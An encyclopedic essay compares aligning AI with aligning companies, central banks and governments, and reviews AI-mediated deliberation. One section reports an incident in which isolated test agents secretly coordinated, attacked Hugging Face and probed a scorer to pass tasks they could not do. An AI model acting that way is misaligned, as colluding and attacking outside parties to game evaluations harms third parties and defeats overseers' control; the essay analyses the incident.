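# Whether aligning AI would help align other institutions, and whether AI should help align itself

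## What alignment means for AI and for institutions

AI alignment is the work of getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue what the people it should serve want. This is hard because developers do not write out a modern system's behaviour. They train the system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it towards higher scores. The trained system can end up pursuing something close to what the developers intended, but not the same. Institutions posed a similar problem long before computers. An institution here means a lasting organisation of people, or a lasting set of rules they follow, such as a company, a government, a court or a market. People set one up for a purpose, it acts with some independence, and years later it is often doing something else. In the wider sense, alignment is getting any system that acts with some independence to pursue what the people it should serve want.

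Comparing these cases raises the questions of whether aligning AI would also help align institutions, and whether AI systems should do some of the work of aligning AI. Both concern whether AI is the alignment problem to solve first. If a solution for AI would also work for companies and governments, or provide the means of fixing them, it makes sense to put effort into AI and let the rest wait. If a fairly weak AI system that people can trust could help align a stronger one, it makes sense to align the weak one and build from there. Both plans depend heavily on the first success. Critics of the first plan reply that AI has powers and properties that institutions lack, and that solving one alignment problem leaves the others unsolved. Critics of the second worry about relying on a system to find flaws that it may share.

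### The parts of an alignment problem

Alignment means making lasting changes to how a system with some intelligence of its own behaves, for the sake of something people value. A change in trade rules has a lasting effect on a market because it alters how the market behaves for years. One extra barrel of oil moves the market only for a moment, so adding it would not count as aligning the market.

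One scheme from the literature on AI alignment sets out any such problem in five parts:

1. the system itself;
2. a model of the system, meaning a simplified picture of what sort of thing it is;
3. a workable statement of the goal, since "what people value" is too vague to build on;
4. a theory that links possible interventions to the behaviour they would produce;
5. the practical know-how to carry the interventions out.

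When a legislature orders a central bank to seek high employment and stable prices, as US law requires of the Federal Reserve, the system is the bank, with its governors, economists and legal powers. Legislators might model it as a committee of officials who care about their reputations and know more about the economy than their supervisors do. The workable statement of the goal is the pair of targets, which stand in for something much wider, perhaps the country's prosperity. The theory comes from economics and political science, and predicts, for instance, that governors with long terms will be less tempted to cut interest rates just before an election. The know-how lies in drafting the statute, picking governors and asking the right questions at hearings.

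The goal has had the most eventful history of the five. *Our Skynet Moment*, a chapter of a 2017 book by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, retells the political economist Mark Blyth's account of how Western governments changed their economic target. For some decades after the Second World War, they aimed for full employment. That worked until wages and prices began to push each other up, and from the 1970s governments targeted low inflation instead. The Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker had inflation under control by the early 1980s, but with very high interest rates and high unemployment. Blyth draws the lesson known as Goodhart's law, that a measure loses its value once policymakers target it for long enough. Economists dispute how much of the 1970s inflation to blame on the employment target (oil prices also rose steeply), but the episode does show societies changing the goal of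 a running institution after seeing the results of the old one.

The same five parts apply to an AI model. The system is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. People commonly model it as the product of a search, in which training looks for settings of those numbers that score well. Developers want it to be helpful and honest, and the workable version of that goal is often a score based on human ratings of its answers. A theory should predict how a given choice of data or scoring will shape behaviour in situations that never came up in training, but developers have only fragments of such a theory. They do have considerable know-how in choosing data, running the training and testing the result. Some of the five parts may be harder for AI than for institutions and some easier, which affects how much can carry over between them.

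### Principals, agents and proxies

Economists describe this problem in terms of a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. The agent may have different aims from the principal, or know more, and what the principal loses as a result is the agency cost. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined that cost as the sum of monitoring expenditure, bonding expenditure and residual loss. Suppose a shop owner hires a manager. She pays an accountant to check the books (monitoring), he takes out insurance that will repay her if money goes missing (bonding), and she still loses money because he buys stock from a friend whose prices are a little high (residual loss). Jensen and Meckling held that a principal can rarely secure perfect decisions at no cost, and they saw the problem in universities, unions and government bureaus as well as at every level of a firm.

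*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same accounting to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions on someone's behalf. Letting an agent do more without asking lowers the monitoring cost, because the principal reviews less, but raises the residual loss, because more can go wrong. Performance pay, the usual remedy for managers who act against their principals' interests, does not work on software.

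Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, observe that economists usually take an agent's goals as given and look for incentives, whereas AI developers try to give the agent its goals. They doubt that the gap is as wide as it looks, because parents and military leaders instil goals as well as rewarding behaviour, and programmers often have to work around a system they cannot freely redesign. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, also treats AI alignment as a special case of the wider problem of coordinating agents whose goals and information differ, but sees a sharper difference between human and AI agents. LaCroix argues that a human agent brings values to the job, while an AI system has only the objective that its makers programmed. That description fits a system whose makers write out its full objective better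 than it fits a trained network, because training can produce aims that nobody specified.

LaCroix notes that in the economic models, conflicting aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for problems to arise. An agent who wants exactly what the principal wants can still do the wrong thing if one of them knows something the other does not.

A principal often cannot give an agent the goal itself, so it gives a proxy, a measurable stand-in that can diverge from the goal when the agent pursues it hard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly", which closes the tickets without solving the problems. People in call centres with quotas have presumably done the same. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models this idea with an AI agent in a firm. The agent divides its capacity, A, between useful services,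 a, and an unauthorised task, b, so that A = a + b and every unit of b reduces a. Its objective includes both the firm's expected profit and a proxy score earned from the unauthorised task, which in a software firm might be passing performance evaluations without delivering the software. The owner hires workers only after the agent has committed to a split, so the owner has to plan around the useful services that remain. In one extension of the model, owners can pay for verification to improve their control, which is a form of monitoring expenditure.

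### Aligned with whom

This leaves open who the principal is, and Korinek and Balwit give two answers. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society at large, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a developer who wants a fair résumé-screening program leaves race out of the training data. The program still infers race from names, addresses and schools, and makes biased decisions. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the program did not do what its operator wanted. In another example, a developer builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, finds that it is making politics much more polarised, and keeps running it. This is a failure of social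 alignment, because the system did what he wanted but harmed the public. If the polarisation were instead an unwelcome surprise to him, Korinek and Balwit would call the same software a failure of direct alignment.

The gap between the two kinds of alignment consists of externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated. Social alignment does not require eliminating them. Competing companies harm one another, for example, but most societies accept that harm because competition benefits buyers.

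It is harder to know what to do when society has no settled view. With three people and three options, pairwise votes can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule short of dictatorship can meet a few modest conditions and always produce a consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ordering, which leaves some options unranked against each other. They call a system socially aligned if its choices follow the comparisons society generally agrees on, and they leave the contested ones to politics and governance.

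The distinction applies to institutions as well as software. If a factory's manager does exactly what the shareholders want and poisons the river, the factory has a very low agency cost but is socially misaligned.

### Companies as "slow AIs"

Some writers go further and argue that companies are already misaligned AIs. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017, the science fiction writer Charles Stross described "the very old, very slow AI's we call corporations". He dated their arrival to between 1553 and 1844, the year the British government let anyone register a company for a fee. A corporation is legally a person, has goals, and can replace anyone in it, including the chief executive, much as a body replaces cells. Stross argued that whatever a company's overt business, it must bring in revenue to survive. He compared this to the paperclip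 maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips. Companies sometimes earn revenue by selling a good product, and sometimes by changing their surroundings so that the money comes in regardless. Stross's main example of the latter was the car industry, which paid lobbyists to get laws that favoured cars.

Boing Boing (2017), in its notice of the talk, attributed the same view to the writer Ted Chiang. O'Reilly had made a similar case about markets in his book of that year, and his *What'd I miss?* repeats the book's description of today's capital markets as "the first rogue AI". Later, O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, credited Stross with the "slow AIs" comparison and argued that the people in charge of companies could restrain them, but hold stock options and so gain from the same rising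 share price whose pursuit they are supposed to limit. O'Reilly also argued that companies need to change first, because the AI systems they build will inherit their objectives. Loukides (2019), in *Maximizing paper clips*, had already argued that bringing present institutions under control would yield the tools for managing future AI.

One objection to this comparison is older than the comparison itself. Jensen and Meckling thought it seriously misleading to treat a firm as a person with intentions. They saw a firm as a legal fiction that connects many contracts, and its "behaviour" as like that of the wheat market, an outcome of many people's conflicting aims. (O'Reilly blames a popular reading of their paper for the fashion of paying managers in stock.) Korinek and Balwit use a looser definition and count anything as an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. By that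 test, the comparison helps predict that a drug company will lobby against warnings on a profitable painkiller, as O'Reilly reports of Purdue Pharma and OxyContin. It is much less help in finding out who inside the company could have stopped the lobbying.

Stross saw little evidence in 2017 that human-like AI was on the way, and he compared companies to slow AIs to draw attention away from computers and towards companies. People who expect powerful AI soon can draw a different conclusion from the same comparison, which is that whoever learns to align AI might also be able to align companies.

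### Five claims

That hope contains at least four claims, which people often treat as one. The last claim in the list below is about AI helping to align AI.

1. Alignment methods transfer to institutions. What researchers learn from AI about how proxies fail, or how to oversee an agent that knows more than its overseer, would also apply to a company board or a legislature, even one that never used an AI system.

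2. AI is a tool for improving institutions. People would go on running companies and governments, but AI systems that do what their operators ask would help them to forecast, to deliberate and to keep watch on those who act for them.

3. Aligned AI can replace the people in institutions. Institutions drift partly because their managers and officials have aims of their own. AI systems without such aims could fill those posts and carry out the institution's purpose more faithfully.

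4. An aligned superintelligence would settle everything. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, and an aligned one could find and carry out solutions to the remaining alignment problems, so that nobody would need to solve them separately.

5. AI should help align AI. AI systems would do a growing share of the research and checking that alignment requires, with each generation helping people to align the next and more capable one.

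## What carries over from aligning AI to aligning institutions

The blog post *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment* gives the clearest defence of the idea that alignment methods transfer to institutions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The post describes a company as a structure built from parts its founder can only partly trust. The founder has an idea for something valuable, and an investor who cares about the return pays for it. Employees join for a mixture of reasons, such as sharing the profits, helping colleagues, impressing outsiders or pushing their own ideas. Middle managers watch the employees, and the founder mostly sees what the managers report.

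Some plans for aligning AI have much the same structure. In amplification, a method associated with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, a person tackles a hard question with the help of many AI assistants, each working on a piece of it. Developers then train a new AI to imitate the whole team, and repeat the process with copies of the new AI as the assistants. The post points out that hiring a team could be one of these steps, which would make running a company a special case of the method. An employee who destroys documentation so that nobody can replace him then corresponds to an AI component that picked up its own goal during training.

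The post proposes testing a scheme for aligning the parts of an AI by asking whether it would also work on a company's employees. If it wouldn't, there should be a clear reason why. The title suggests a stronger claim, but in the comments the author denies claiming that a solution for AI would fix corporate incentives, and concedes that many AI designs have no clear analogy to a company. The comparison is meant for designs whose parts are opaque.

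### The executive's choice

The post's best example is an executive who owns 1% of a company. If he raises the company's value by 1%, his stake gains 0.01% of the company's original value. If he instead seizes the shares of a rival executive who also owns 1%, in a fight that destroys 1% of the company's value, he ends up with 2% of a company worth 99% of what it was, or 1.98% of the original value. He gains 0.98%, which is 98 times what he would have gained by raising the company's value. The rival loses 1%, and the remaining shareholders together lose 0.98%.

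To see how general this is, let s be the executive's share, g the fraction by which he could raise the company's value, t the extra share he could seize and d the fraction of value that the fight would destroy. Creating value gains him s × g. Fighting gains him (s + t)(1 − d) − s. Fighting therefore pays better whenever

t > s(g + d) / (1 − d).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is about 0.02%, so he would do better to fight even if he seized only a fortieth of the rival's shares. In the post's other case, he could raise the company's value by 5%, or expand his share from 1% to 1.1% while destroying 5% of the value. The right-hand side is then about 0.105%, and he can seize only 0.1%. Creating value is slightly better for him, because it gains him 0.05% of the company's original value, while fighting gains him 0.045%.

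Owners with a small s are the most tempted, because almost all of the damage falls on other people. A board could change the result by detecting and punishing the destruction. The author doesn't know which numbers are realistic, or whether well-behaved executives would eventually win promotion, so the example shows only that the incentive can exist. But it does help separate two kinds of remedy, which are changing what the executive gets for each action and trying to change what he wants. AI developers work mainly on the second, but a board can do very little to change what an executive wants, short of hiring somebody else.

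Supervision carries over more easily. Suppose engineers at a social network are told to increase clicks. An executive who commissions research on what users value could learn that a tool for finding fairly clickable posts makes the product better, while a tool for finding the most clickable posts makes it worse. She can check that claim without understanding how either tool works. If an ethics researcher reports that the original product does harm, checking is much harder. The executive may not know what an alternative would cost, or be able to tell a real discovery from an attempt to take credit away from a politically weak team. Developers who ask one AI system to criticise another's work have a similar problem, since the critic can be wrong or rewarded for sounding right. A good solution might help both executives and AI developers.

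### What an institution would need

As another test, a commenter under the post asked whether a future paper on AI safety would help people in a world without computers align their corporations. The commenter thought it would not help much, because many AI safety methods assume that people can write a goal into the system, watch its thoughts or duplicate it.

Most of today's AI systems learn how to behave through training on human feedback. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers first train a model on a broad body of text. People rank samples of its output, and the developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would score an answer. They then adjust the original model so that its answers score highly. To do this they use gradient descent, a technique that calculates whether a small increase in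 each of the model's billions of numbers would raise or lower the score.

Institutions lack two things that AI training relies on: a large set of adjustable parts, each with a small and measurable effect on behaviour, and a great many scored trials. A legislature can change a rule for hospitals, but it may wait years for the results, and by then the population, the medicines and the minister have all changed. Companies give employees feedback through bonuses and appraisals, but these change an employee's incentives for the year, whereas training changes the system that makes the choice.

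The weaknesses of feedback training carry over to institutions better than the method does. Chai argues that it shapes a system's outputs without controlling what produces them, that no supervisor can follow an agent through thousands of steps, and that the system may learn to look good to its evaluator. He also objects that the people giving feedback want incompatible things, such as honesty and kindness, and that averaging their rankings hides the conflict. Most of these problems also arise in annual staff appraisals. Institutions already knew about them, though, so it is not clear how much they would gain from computer scientists' account of them.

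Inspecting a system's internals is the method that differs most between AI and institutions. Researchers can record every number inside a neural network while it works, and run the same input again with one number changed, though they understand only part of what they find. Much of an institution's thinking happens in people's heads, where nobody can do this, so investigators have to rely on minutes, emails, accounts and interviews. But these are in a language investigators understand, a court can compel people to provide them, and some employees will volunteer what their managers would prefer to hide.

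Developers can also test copies of a model before releasing it. They can put the copies through thousands of invented situations, wipe the memory of each situation, and compare versions that differ in a single respect. Nobody can make a thousand copies of a finance ministry and give each a different banking crisis, because an institution is made partly of buildings, equipment and particular people, and the people would remember the exercise. Governments have rough substitutes, such as pilot schemes, war games and stress tests for banks. These test a plan or a balance sheet quite well, but they are weaker evidence of what officials would do if they thought nobody was watching. AI systems can sometimes recognise a test, which makes tests of them less reliable too.

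Finally, developers can try to change an AI's goals by training it further or starting again, though they cannot yet be sure that a particular goal will stick. A company can rewrite its mission statement, but it still employs the same people, with the same goals. If managers had the technology to write new goals into their staff, aligning a company would be the same problem as aligning AI, but less ethical. Another commenter wondered how nature keeps cells loyal to a body or ants to an anthill, and suspected that most of the answers, applied to a company, would mean something like executing all the employees if it fails.

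Some institutions are designed from scratch. A founder can choose the legal structure, reporting lines and pay scheme before hiring anybody, and the delegates who drafted the US constitution in 1787 had some of the same freedom. Even they had to work with the people available. Most reformers have less freedom, because they have to change an institution while it keeps running. An AI developer comes closer to designing from scratch, but a trained network also has a structure that nobody chose in detail.

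The methods that carry over to institutions treat an agent as a black box and work through its tasks, its information and the consequences of its actions. Examples include splitting up a job so that others can check each piece, and having two experts argue in front of a judge. Courts, auditors and accounts departments were doing such things long before anyone tried them on AI, so the methods that transfer best offer institutions the least that is new. The exception would be a real advance in how a weak supervisor can check a strong expert, which would be as useful to a ministry as to an AI laboratory.

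### What institutions already have

Despite these gaps, institutions start with several large advantages. They are made of people, who already care about most of the things that other people care about. A manager who tells her staff to cut the heating bill does not have to add that the building should stay warm enough to work in, because they share her concepts and much of her common sense about what an instruction leaves out. An AI system may have different concepts, and its developers can discover this late.

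The designer of an institution therefore has to preserve values that its members already have as the organisation grows, while the designer of an AI has to get values into a machine that did not have them. But good people can make up a bad organisation. Every executive in the share example may be kind to his children. Power can also change people, or reveal what they wanted all along. So this difference alone does not justify some people's conclusion that institutions are the easier problem and should come first.

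Institutions also operate under law. A company that cheats its suppliers can end up in court, and one that breaks its contracts will struggle to find new partners. These penalties work because the company is not vastly more capable than the courts, the police and its rivals put together. If an agent could outwit or overpower all of them, it would have little reason to honor a contract, and its behavior would depend much more on its own goals.

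Perhaps the most important difference is that institutions depend on people's consent. Tax offices need clerks, armies need soldiers, and shops need staff and customers. Some alignment researchers reject the comparison with AI for this reason. They accept that an institution, like an AI, can be a powerful agent with interests of its own, but argue that institutions tend to be weak whenever those interests conflict with something their members all want. They think this makes the danger so much smaller that it counts as a different kind of danger. They also doubt that the technical work transfers, because they think much of the difficulty with AI comes from how developers make it, by searching for behaviour that does well in tests, and much of the hope comes from techniques that only work on AI.

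This is a strong reply to the fear that a company will turn on everybody, including its own staff and owners. It is much weaker where the victims are outsiders whose consent the company never needed. The 2025 post *My take on AI alignment, corporate misalignment and DAOs* (DAOs are organisations that run on rules written in software) argued that because we still fail to align corporations with the public good, nobody can yet solve alignment problems. It assumed that the early corporations at least set out to serve the public. A commenter brought up colonial subjects and judged those corporations no better aligned with humanity as a whole than modern AI companies, and arguably a lot worse. The author accepted the correction. The need for consent protects the people who can withhold it, which can leave out most of those affected.

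### What AI has that institutions lack

An AI system may not need anyone's consent in this sense. If software can do the work of clerks and soldiers, nobody has to persuade them to turn up. That would remove the restraint the reply about consent relies on, whether the AI acts for itself or for a small group of owners.

Speed matters too. An institution cannot think much faster than the members who do most of its thinking. People who make a mistake in setting up a government usually have months or years to notice it. Western governments had decades to find out what was wrong with their employment target before they replaced it. People generally learn what they want by watching a system pursue a rough version of it and seeing what goes wrong. A fast enough AI could do the damage before anyone learned from it. Companies sometimes grow too fast for their founders to correct problems in time,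 so AI's speed makes an old problem worse.

Developers can also improve AI in a way that nobody can improve a human brain. They expect each version to be better than the last, and a small lead today might become a large one later, so they have a reason to race and to skimp on checking. An AI might eventually alter itself too. Americans could similarly, in principle, amend the part of their constitution that governs amendments, but a constitution acts only through people, and people seem to change themselves rather little.

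A developer with enough computers can also start a thousand copies of a model in minutes, whereas a company that wants a thousand more engineers has to find, pay and train them. The engineers will disagree with one another, but the copies share the same skills and probably the same blind spots.

An incident in July 2026 gave some evidence of what many copies can do together. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, on cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to leave each other messages, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the research nonprofit METR. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.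 They were apparently looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked so that they could pass tasks they could not do.

The group soon resembled an organisation. An agent posted the first message on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 agents joined within a few hours. The attack was under way on the 11th. One agent acted as coordinator. It divided the research into several lines of work, handed out hundreds of assignments, and complained about duplicated effort. Wijk and colleagues estimated that it sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Other agents passed its tasks on, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. The agents developed norms for claiming a job, vetoing an action or telling others to stop. They also got into conflicts and did not always coordinate well.

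An agent working alone could not run some of their experiments, because running them was likely to wreck its own task. Recruiters looked for agents with little working time left and pressed them to volunteer. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quoted Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, on the agents' "rational sacrifice" for the greater good, and David Rein of METR, who called the group a "complex mini-society". "Sacrifice" may be too generous a word, because many of the agents believed they had already spoiled their own chance of a pass and so had very little to lose by volunteering.

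Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. One agent decided not to take part and described the activity as malicious. A reader of the forum post, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, asked for its name so that people could honour the agent. If 500 employees had received the same request, several of them would probably have called the police, a lawyer or a newspaper.

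OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 533 came from the small minority that had found the board and stayed on it, mostly to cheat, so the figure is little evidence of what the others would have done. Wijk and colleagues also had to leave much of the reading to AI systems they considered unreliable, and they could not tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. During the period investigated, the agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for. They had worked out early on how to produce the answers the scorer required, but held back because they thought it would check how they had got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Human bureaucracies have also put a great deal of effort into satisfying rules that nobody was enforcing.

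The agents still depended on computers that people owned, and their activity fell sharply once many of their runs ended. But in under three days, without a payroll or legal standing, they had formed a working organisation whose members did not resist as human members often do. The claim that institutions are weak against the shared interests of their members is not reassuring if those members are copies of a model with the wrong interests.

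### The Federal Reserve and a machine to replace it

It is fairer to compare the Federal Reserve with an AI that has the same abilities and the same control over the economy than with a chatbot. People who think institutions are badly aligned often compare them, at least implicitly, with current AI systems. A chatbot seems better aligned than a central bank because it does roughly what its user asks, while a central bank sometimes lets inflation run out of control. But the chatbot also has far less power and far fewer ways to go wrong.

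The Federal Reserve looks rather good on that comparison. It pursues the two goals Congress set for it and stays within the law. It makes mistakes, some of them expensive, but it does not take over other branches of government to hit its inflation target. If developers built an AI that could replace the whole institution and accepted limits and correction as well as the Federal Reserve does now, many people would consider AI alignment solved. The same is largely true of armies, universities and large companies.

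Half of the comparison is a guess, since nobody has built such a machine, and it won't persuade someone who expects capable AI to be obedient by default. The comparison also covers only how well aligned institutions are now, not how hard they would be to improve. The Federal Reserve could be better aligned than its AI replacement and still be harder to change, because it is made of brains, nobody can copy it, and it already exists, with staff and allies who may resist reform.

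If the comparison is roughly right, however, it limits how much institutions could gain from AI alignment. Getting an AI up to the standard of a decent central bank would be a historic achievement, but the method might be of no use to the central bank, which already meets that standard. To make institutions better than they are, AI alignment would have to go well past the standard they have reached, using methods that do not depend on reading, copying or retraining the agent.

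Such a route might come from theory. None of the differences discussed so far is found only in AI. Founders lose control of fast-growing companies, rivals race each other, staff misunderstand instructions, and constitutions provide for their own amendment. AI alignment may be most distinctive in the precision it demands. A judge can run a fair trial without a definition of knowledge, and a finance minister can set a tax without a theory of what makes something an agent, because they can rely on other people's common sense to fill the gaps. Anyone who has to build a mind from simple parts may need exact answers, because the parts have no common sense to fill in what the designer left vague.

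Thermodynamics grew out of work on steam engines and proved useful in many other fields. Work on AI might likewise produce a precise theory of goals and agents, and designers of institutions might learn something new from it. This is the best hope that aligning AI would help align institutions, but it is speculative because no such theory exists. AI training methods have advanced a long way without one, so developers could end up with AI systems that behave well but have no general explanation of why they do.

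### From institutions to AI

More carries over in the other direction, from institutions to AI. *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment* recommends searching the research on company structure for ideas about misaligned parts, and even testing a proposed alignment scheme by running a real company according to it, which would be safer than trying it on a powerful AI. But people and programs fail differently. People get bored and stop paying attention, while a model can do well on its training examples and produce nonsense elsewhere. A commenter observed that two different AI designs might correspond to the same arrangement of human workers and yet behave differently, in which case the human version must mispredict at least one of them. A failure in the company would therefore be a useful warning about incentives, but a success would be much weaker evidence that the scheme would work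 on an AI.

LaCroix uses the more exact vocabulary of economics to sort alignment failures along three axes. An agent's objective may be a poor proxy for what the principal wants, the principal may know too little about the agent, or there may be several principals who want different things. Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on the others. Problems can also make each other worse, as when police use software to predict where crime will happen. The software learns from arrest records, which reflect where officers have been as well as where crimes took place. It sends more officers to heavily policed districts, they make more arrests there, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. Residents of those districts are affected most and have the least power to correct the problem.

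LaCroix also applies the economists' three forms of unequal information to AI. With adverse selection, a principal does not know what an agent is like before taking it on, as when a company adopts an AI model whose workings it does not understand. With moral hazard, the principal cannot see whether the agent is acting faithfully on the job. With non-verifiability, an outsider such as a court could not check. These distinctions help sort safety work, since testing before release addresses a different problem from monitoring afterwards. The economists' remedies do not automatically carry over, because many of them depend on the agent minding the loss of pay, position or reputation.

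LaCroix hypothesizes from the three axes that an AI system becomes harder to align as it becomes more general, is used more widely, and affects more varied people. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had a narrow target and few people with a direct stake in it. A general chatbot has to serve users who disagree about what a good answer is. LaCroix presents this as a structural claim, not a theorem. It seems right about disagreement between principals but less obviously right about objectives, because a more capable model may also be better at working out what somebody meant.

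LaCroix concludes that alignment is a problem of governance, and that talking about solving it is a category mistake. Institutions would have to keep deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what to give up for it. This view seems too strong for direct alignment, because whether an AI tries to do what its operator asks is partly an engineering question, and no committee could govern an AI that did not try. LaCroix has a point about social alignment, because engineering cannot settle disagreements between people who want different things. If so, aligned AI depends on working institutions and cannot simply be used to repair them.

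Chai borrows from economics to design the inside of an AI system. He compares feedback training to a city that has no property rights and keeps order by posting a policeman at every transaction. In a better city, people would gain more from honest dealing than from theft. In the AI version, designers divide a system into five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation. Each module receives computing resources according to its performance and can restrain some of the others. Chai uses the economist Ronald Coase's account of why firms exist to explain why there should be only a few modules. Competition itself uses resources, and if every small part of the network had to compete with every other, the system would spend all its effort on bargaining.

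Suppose a user asks a question and the easiest response is to make up a plausible answer. The knowledge module detects a conflict with its stored facts and penalises the module that took the shortcut. The rules module penalises the one that made up the content. In later rounds, these modules get fewer resources, and making things up stops being the easiest option. People would still choose the modules, set the initial strength of the links between them, and watch for warning signs, such as the rules module losing nearly all its resources. Chai compares these three jobs to writing a constitution, passing laws and running a central bank.

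Chai acknowledges that the designers have biases of their own and that the modules might settle into bland, inoffensive answers that help nobody. He also says the scheme cannot determine which values to build in and will always need human oversight. He aims only to make misalignment costly, detectable and correctable. He argues for the scheme from economic theory and his own companion papers, but reports no experiment showing that a system built this way behaves better than one trained in the ordinary way.

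Economists are familiar with two further problems. First, the damage Chai describes falls inside the system, where an invented fact corrupts the system's own knowledge. A system that kept accurate records for itself but lied to the user would avoid most of this damage, and the harm to the user would be an externality. Second, competition restrains the parties only as long as they do not collude. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were meant to work separately, but once they could communicate, they pooled their efforts against the scorer. Competition authorities often learn of cartels because one member confesses in return for leniency. Chai's human monitors could watch for collusion between modules, but they would need some equivalent of the member who confesses.

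## Using AI to help institutions decide and coordinate

Even if few alignment methods would work on a ministry, the ministry could use AI as a tool while its people stayed in charge. The tool would take in opinions, offers, rules or records and produce something people could accept, change or ignore. People have tried or proposed this for finding common ground among citizens, negotiating agreements, designing rules, and monitoring officials and firms. Some also hope that institutions improved this way could keep AI from doing great harm, even before anyone has solved AI alignment.

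### Finding common ground

Several countries, including France and Canada, have used citizens' assemblies to help settle national questions. An assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who meet to discuss an issue. Assemblies are expensive and have to be fairly small, and some members get heard more than others.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tried to get round these limits with an AI mediator. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. About five people consider a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each privately writes a short opinion. A language model turns the opinions into many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The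 system then holds a simulated election in which every member's predicted vote counts equally. The members rank the leading statements themselves, criticise the winner in writing, and rank a new set that takes the criticisms into account. They end up with a paragraph that most of them can endorse.

In one experiment with 439 people in 75 groups, a randomly chosen member of each group competed with the machine as a mediator. These amateur mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The groups slightly favored the machine, preferring its statement 56% of the time.

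The machine also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages for and against, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average after deliberation, but did not change in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. However, when a human mediator's statement won, members' views converged in much the same way. The benefit may come mostly from having a go-between who consults everyone privately, as human mediators have long done. The machine's advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds and might work for hundreds of people, though the experiments never used groups larger than about five.

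Most of the 5,734 participants came from an online recruitment platform. To test the machine on a better cross-section of the public, Tessler and colleagues also recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity, region and other respects. They discussed nine questions in three weekly online sessions. Opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of the questions, though the evidence for three of those shifts was marginal. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while opinion on Brexit did not move.

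The statements reflected the minority's views as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and the first round of statements gave their opinions that much weight. The weight rose to 36% after the criticisms. But the machine cannot check facts, and the online assembly left out the expert testimony that a real one would hear, so a badly informed group could end up with a clear, fair summary of mistaken views.

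No independent team seems to have repeated the main experiments, so it is hard to say how well the results would hold up elsewhere. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes relatively little empirical work on whether such tools work. Much of the later writing extends or criticises the idea. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, and that a machine built to maximise agreement may get in the way of people reasoning for themselves. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by pointing out that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly.

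It is also unclear who would take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) warns that some groups may be much less willing than others to accept AI mediation, so an assembly could be unrepresentative from the start even with a fair mediator. People's attention remains limited, too. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that a machine can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back when the discussion moves on. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. These would save people a lot of effort but take them a step further from the decision, and some writers fear that many such steps would add up to a general loss of human influence.

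In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) are much more ambitious. They want to build tools of this kind into governments and companies, and to use them to set the goals of powerful AI systems. (Others now call the aim of aligning AI and institutions together "full-stack alignment".) They picture the will of humanity as a huge table with a row for each person, but take no position on how to combine the rows into a decision, a step to which Arrow's theorem applies. The Habermas Machine has to use some voting rule, and whoever picks that rule makes a political choice on behalf of the machine's users.

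### Negotiating agreements

Negotiators usually know things they would rather not tell each other. Suppose the owner of a workshop would accept £200,000 and a buyer would pay up to £230,000, but both bluff and the talks fail. A mediator who heard both figures in confidence could tell them that a deal is possible and suggest a price. An AI mediator could do this cheaply for thousands of small disputes, and the parties could delete it afterwards along with everything they had told it.

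That would not remove the reason to bluff. A seller who expects the mediator to split the difference may claim to need £225,000. If the buyer claims to have only £210,000, the mediator will report that no deal is possible. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under fairly general conditions, no procedure can secure every worthwhile deal between a buyer and a seller whose true limits are private unless an outsider subsidises it. A more intelligent mediator could avoid this problem only by finding out the true figures some other way.

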